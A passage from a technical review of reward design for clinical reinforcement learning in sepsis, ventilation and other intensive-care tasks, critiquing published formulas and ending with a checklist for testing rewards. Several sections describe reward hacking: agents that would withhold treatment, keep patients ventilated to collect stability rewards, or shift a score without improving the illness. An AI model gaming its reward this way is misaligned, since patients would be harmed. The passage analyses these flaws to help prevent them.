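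The same code subtracts 0.0625 from the reward for each hour at the lowest dose of either drug. At the start of a 72-hour record, one hour of treatment would lower the return even if it changed the patient's final measurements from the worst possible to the best possible. In the last hour, the same dose would raise the return only if it improved the measurements by more than half their range. An agent that maximised this reward exactly would hardly treat anyone. If Xu and colleagues set the last potential to zero, as the invariance theorem requires, the best policy would be never to treat.

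The decay can give early and late improvement the same return, although Xu and colleagues claim that it forces the agent to stabilise patients early. Suppose that one patient's health potential, before decay, rises from 0.3 to 0.9 in the first hour and stays there, while another's makes the same rise only in the last hour. Apart from treatment costs, both have a return of −0.15. The first patient earns a larger reward for the improvement, but then loses the difference as the potential decays.

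The decay favours shorter records, whether they end in discharge or death. For a patient who dies after 30 hours with a health potential of 0.4 before decay, the last potential adds 0.19 to the return. For a patient who is alive after 72 hours with a potential of 0.9 before decay, it adds only 0.15. The NEWS2 reward has the same fault.

The trained policies did not stop treating patients, probably because the algorithm restricts the agent to doses that doctors commonly gave. They did give lower doses than policies trained on conventional rewards, as the formula would suggest. Xu and colleagues used weighted importance sampling to compare the policies:

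| Reward used in training | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clinicians' recorded treatment) | −54.50 | −56.94 | −87.61 |
| Outcome only | −45.34 | −31.06 | −34.95 |
| Intermediate reward only (SOFA for sepsis) | −13.12 | −24.97 | −38.97 |
| Outcome and intermediate reward | −17.73 | −24.30 | −35.57 |
| medR, using GPT-4 | −12.37 | −18.96 | −34.73 |

For sepsis, medR's lead over the outcome reward is large, but its lead over the SOFA reward is small and the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap. For dialysis, medR is almost level with the outcome reward. These scores do not measure survival. They come from a reward written by another language model, DeepSeek-R1, which Xu and colleagues used to put all the policies on one scale. An agent trained only on survival may score badly because its training had a different goal. If DeepSeek-R1's reward also gives higher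 scores for low doses and normal measurements, medR would have an advantage whatever happened to the patients.

Survival does affect which reward is chosen. The language model writes 20 candidates, and one of the three selection criteria is how well a candidate's total reward correlates with a score based on survival and a stable SOFA. The chosen sepsis reward has a correlation of 0.68. But doctors give more drugs to the sickest patients, so the treatment penalty alone would tend to give patients who died a lower total. The SOFA part of this criterion is also flawed. As printed, it gives credit for staying within two points of the admission score, so a patient whose score falls from 12 to 4 gets less credit than one who stays at 12.

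The potential-based form still improves on some earlier rewards. In *medDreamer*, Xu, Perera and colleagues (2025) rewarded a ventilator agent at every step for keeping mean blood pressure between 70 and 80 mmHg and oxygen saturation between 94 and 98 per cent. An agent can collect such rewards for as long as the patient stays on the ventilator. In *MEDR*, which shares several authors with *medDreamer*, an example of a reward likely to cause reward hacking is a bonus for blood pressure in the same range.

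Adding a survival reward and setting the last potential to zero would solve much of medR's problem, but the treatment penalty would also have to be much smaller. If survival were worth 1, sixteen hours of the lowest dose of one drug would reduce the total reward as much as a death.

### Frequent rewards as a filter

*Pruning the Way to Reliable Policies* (Shirali, Schubert and Alaa, 2023) uses SOFA and lactate only to narrow the choice of doses. Its algorithm first learns a separate Q-function for each of five rewards, one for survival at 90 days and four for falls in SOFA and in lactate over four and eight hours. Because the right weights for these rewards are unknown, the algorithm draws many random sets of weights and picks a promising dose under each. It keeps every dose that it picks at least once. A second agent then chooses among the remaining doses, with a reward of 100 for survival,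 −100 for death and no intermediate rewards.

They tested this on 20,912 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III, with the usual 25 dose combinations. A parameter, β, controls how strict the filter is:

| β | Average number of doses left | Clinicians' choice still available | Estimated value (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19.7 | 95% | 32 ± 12 |
| 40 | 11.6 | 83% | 41 ± 15 |
| 160 | 4.1 | 49% | 66 ± 19 |

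The clinicians' own treatment had a value of 51.9, compared with 66 for the strictest filter. Without discounting, these values correspond to about 76 and 83 per cent survival, but the difference is smaller than the standard error. In about half of all cases, the strictest filter also excluded the dose that the clinicians gave. Most of the excluded combinations were extreme or inconsistent, such as a high vasopressor dose with little fluid, but the filter must also have excluded many ordinary decisions.

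Results were clearer in a simulator where a patient with sepsis can receive antibiotics, vasopressors and ventilation. The patient goes home once all vital signs are normal and treatment has stopped, and dies if three or more vital signs become abnormal. When Shirali and colleagues added rewards based on vital signs directly to ordinary Q-learning, performance depended heavily on the weight given to those rewards. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowered the average return from 2 to −8, worse than with the outcome reward alone. With a well-chosen weight, ordinary Q-learning did about as well as the filter, but the filter worked well across a range of weights.

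This is some of the most direct evidence that intermediate clinical rewards can either help or harm the same agent. But these rewards probably look better in the simulator than they would in practice, because abnormal vital signs cause the simulated patients' deaths.

The filter cannot make the second agent pursue a lower SOFA score, because that agent is never rewarded for one. The filter's main risk is excluding a dose that would have saved lives. For example, if it removes norepinephrine because the drug counts towards SOFA, the second agent cannot choose the drug, even if the survival data strongly favour it. Keeping more doses reduces this risk, but in this study the looser filters had lower estimated values than the clinicians' treatment.

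### Rewards that the records can evaluate

Hospital records contain little information about policies that differ greatly from normal practice. Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation*, therefore test a reward by the policy it produces. They call a reward admissible if that policy's value is close to that of the clinicians' decisions and can be estimated from the records with reasonable confidence. If a designer's chosen reward weights fail this test, the paper's algorithm searches for the nearest weights that pass.

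They applied this to decisions about when to take patients off a ventilator. The reward penalized time on the ventilator beyond 48 hours, having to put the patient back on it, and abnormal vital signs while off it. Anyone reusing the reward should check its formula, because the first term, as printed, gives a bonus for the first 48 hours instead of a penalty for later ones.

To see how much evidence supported each policy, Prasad and colleagues calculated its effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted patients that would give an equally precise estimate:

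| Designer's starting reward | Effective sample size at first | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the ventilator only | 2.0 | 13.3 |
| Return to the ventilator only | 24.6 | 32.7 |
| Abnormal vital signs only | 113.1 | 119.1 |
| All three equally | 79.9 | 95.6 |

A reward for shortening ventilation alone led to a policy whose estimated value depended on the equivalent of only two patients. The search moved 18 per cent of the weight to the other penalties, which raised this to the equivalent of 13 patients, still very few from a test set of 3,883 admissions.

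The method also tends to preserve existing habits. Most of the admissible rewards put a large weight on abnormal vital signs when a patient is off the ventilator, which leads to cautious decisions like those in the records. Prasad and colleagues say that clinicians tend to keep patients on ventilators too long. A reward that corrected this could fail the test because it departs from current practice. Their data also included only patients who left hospital alive, so they could not measure how any of these rewards affected deaths.

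### Guidelines as limits or rewards

Clinical guidelines can also keep a policy within reasonable bounds. *Guideline informed reinforcement learning for mechanical ventilation in critical care* (2024), by den Hengst and co-authors, uses guidelines to impose safety constraints and to change the reward to better balance short-term and long-term results. Off-policy evaluation suggested that the approach could reduce deaths within 90 days while keeping ventilation gentle on the lungs.

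A constraint has an advantage over a penalty because the agent can't make up for breaking it by earning rewards elsewhere. A firm limit on breath size, for example, would hold even if larger breaths quickly improved a patient's APACHE II score. But a limit is only as good as the guideline it is based on, which may not cover a patient's unusual needs.

In *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices*, Tumay, Sun and colleagues (2025) put clinical advice into the reward instead. Their agent gradually reduces the support from a pump that assists the heart. It receives rewards for healthy blood pressure, heart rate and pulse strength, and for reducing support while the patient is stable. It receives a penalty for changing the pump by more than two levels at once, which matches the manufacturer's advice to reduce support two levels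 at a time. An agent could still make a larger change if the other rewards outweighed the penalty.

Tumay and colleagues report a 28 per cent higher reward than other offline methods and 82.6 per cent better results on clinical measures. But the evaluation also used the penalty for abrupt changes and the bonus for reducing support as clinical measures. The results therefore show that the agent learned in their simulator to follow the advice, but they don't show that following it led to better recoveries.

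Another option is to replace survival with a more informative outcome. Xu and colleagues report that Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025) used a reward based on the number of days a patient spends off the ventilator in *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions*. Xu and colleagues considered this reward for their own ventilation patients but found that it gave too little feedback for efficient training.

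### Finding treatments to avoid

In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) aim only to identify dangerous treatments, not to choose the best one. They define a dead-end as a state from which the patient will die whatever doctors do next. To find these states, they train one network with a reward of −1 for death and another with a reward of 1 for survival. All other rewards are zero and γ is 1.

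With these rewards, a value of −0.8 from the first network means that the patient has at least an 80 per cent chance of dying after the treatment, even with the best possible care from then on. Fatemi and colleagues prove that a policy is safe, in their sense, if it never chooses a treatment with a higher probability than the patient's best chance of surviving after it, so the policy could choose this treatment at most 20 per cent of the time. The second network provides a check, since no state with a good chance of survival can be a dead-end.

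This method warns doctors at each step without using a risk score as a reward. It also differs from an ordinary mortality prediction, which reflects the care patients actually received. In records of patients with sepsis, the networks detected serious deterioration four to eight hours before doctors intervened. The networks also estimated that 12 per cent of the treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced their chance of survival.

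However, the proof assumes exact values, and the networks have to learn them from patient records. Information missing from those records can make treatments given to the sickest patients look harmful. The 12 per cent figure has the same weakness. The rule also offers little help in choosing between reasonable treatments. If two doses have survival chances of 90 and 85 per cent, a policy could choose the worse one 85 per cent of the time and still satisfy the rule.

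### Rewards learned from doctors and predictions

Designers who can't write a good reward can try to infer one from doctors' decisions, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* (Yu, Liu and Zhao, 2019) applied it to decisions about sedation and about taking patients off ventilators. The method assumes that the recorded treatment was close to optimal, so if doctors were too cautious, the learned reward would include that caution as part of the goal.

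Doctors' decisions also reveal only part of the reward behind them, because adding a potential-based term to a reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Even if doctors always made the best decision, their choices would not show whether they valued a lower SOFA score for itself or only as a sign that the patient would survive.

Sukovic and Radanovic instead learned part of their sepsis reward from judgements about pairs of treatments. At each step, two programs debate whether the agent's dose is better than a baseline policy's, each citing a few of the patient's measurements. A judge model trained on recorded preferences picks the winner. The agent gains 5 points if its dose wins and loses 5 if the baseline's dose wins. The training reward combines these points with the ordinary reward. The judge strongly preferred the resulting policies to the baseline, and their estimated performance on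 survival was almost as good as the baseline's.

The debate reward and the ordinary reward need to be weighted carefully, though. If they count equally, winning six debates adds as much reward as a patient surviving rather than dying. The debate also rewards doses that are easy to justify from the record, even though they may not be effective.

Rewards based on predicted mortality do not require human judgements, but they carry over the effects of past treatment, as in the pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective. Simulated patients can add errors. *Improving counterfactual reasoning with kernelised dynamic mixing models* (Parbhoo, Gottesman and colleagues, 2018) combines a fitted disease model with the records of similar patients to predict how sepsis and HIV will develop. Its planner takes the immediate rewards from the fitted model alone, even where the similar patients' records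 better predict what happens next.

### Checks for a proposed reward

Few of these studies compare reward designs on the same patients using survival as the measure. Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup, in *Reward the Reward Designer* (2025), argue that reward design, more than algorithms, is what holds back reinforcement learning in clinical care. They want researchers to benchmark and publish rewards as contributions in their own right. The faults in published formulas support this, since many of them are visible without any patient data. A reader can check a clinical reward as follows:

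1. **Add up the rewards for imaginary patients.** Include a fast recovery, a slow recovery, a relapse, an early death and a late death, all starting from the same condition. Survivors should have higher totals than patients who die. Use the discount factor from training, and check the signs.
2. **Compare everything with a death.** Work out how many points of SOFA, hours of stability or doses of a drug would outweigh one death. A doctor should be able to say whether that exchange is acceptable.
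3. **Look for ways to change the score without changing the illness.** The agent may control a drug, an oxygen supply or a blood test that counts towards the score. Also check what happens when a measurement is missing or the record ends early.
4. **Ask for evidence from treatments.** Unless the score enters only as a correct potential, the designer needs evidence that treatments that improve it also save lives. A high AUROC is not enough.
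5. **Train the agent again without the score.** Keep the algorithm and the data the same, and judge both policies on survival. Repeat this with several weights, as Roggeveen and colleagues did for ventilation, but include a weight of zero.
6. **Test whether the gain reflects how ill patients were at the start.** Subtracting each patient's predicted outcome before treatment, as Rhee did for stroke, should leave a real benefit largely intact. Doctors should also read individual cases in which the policy departs from normal practice.
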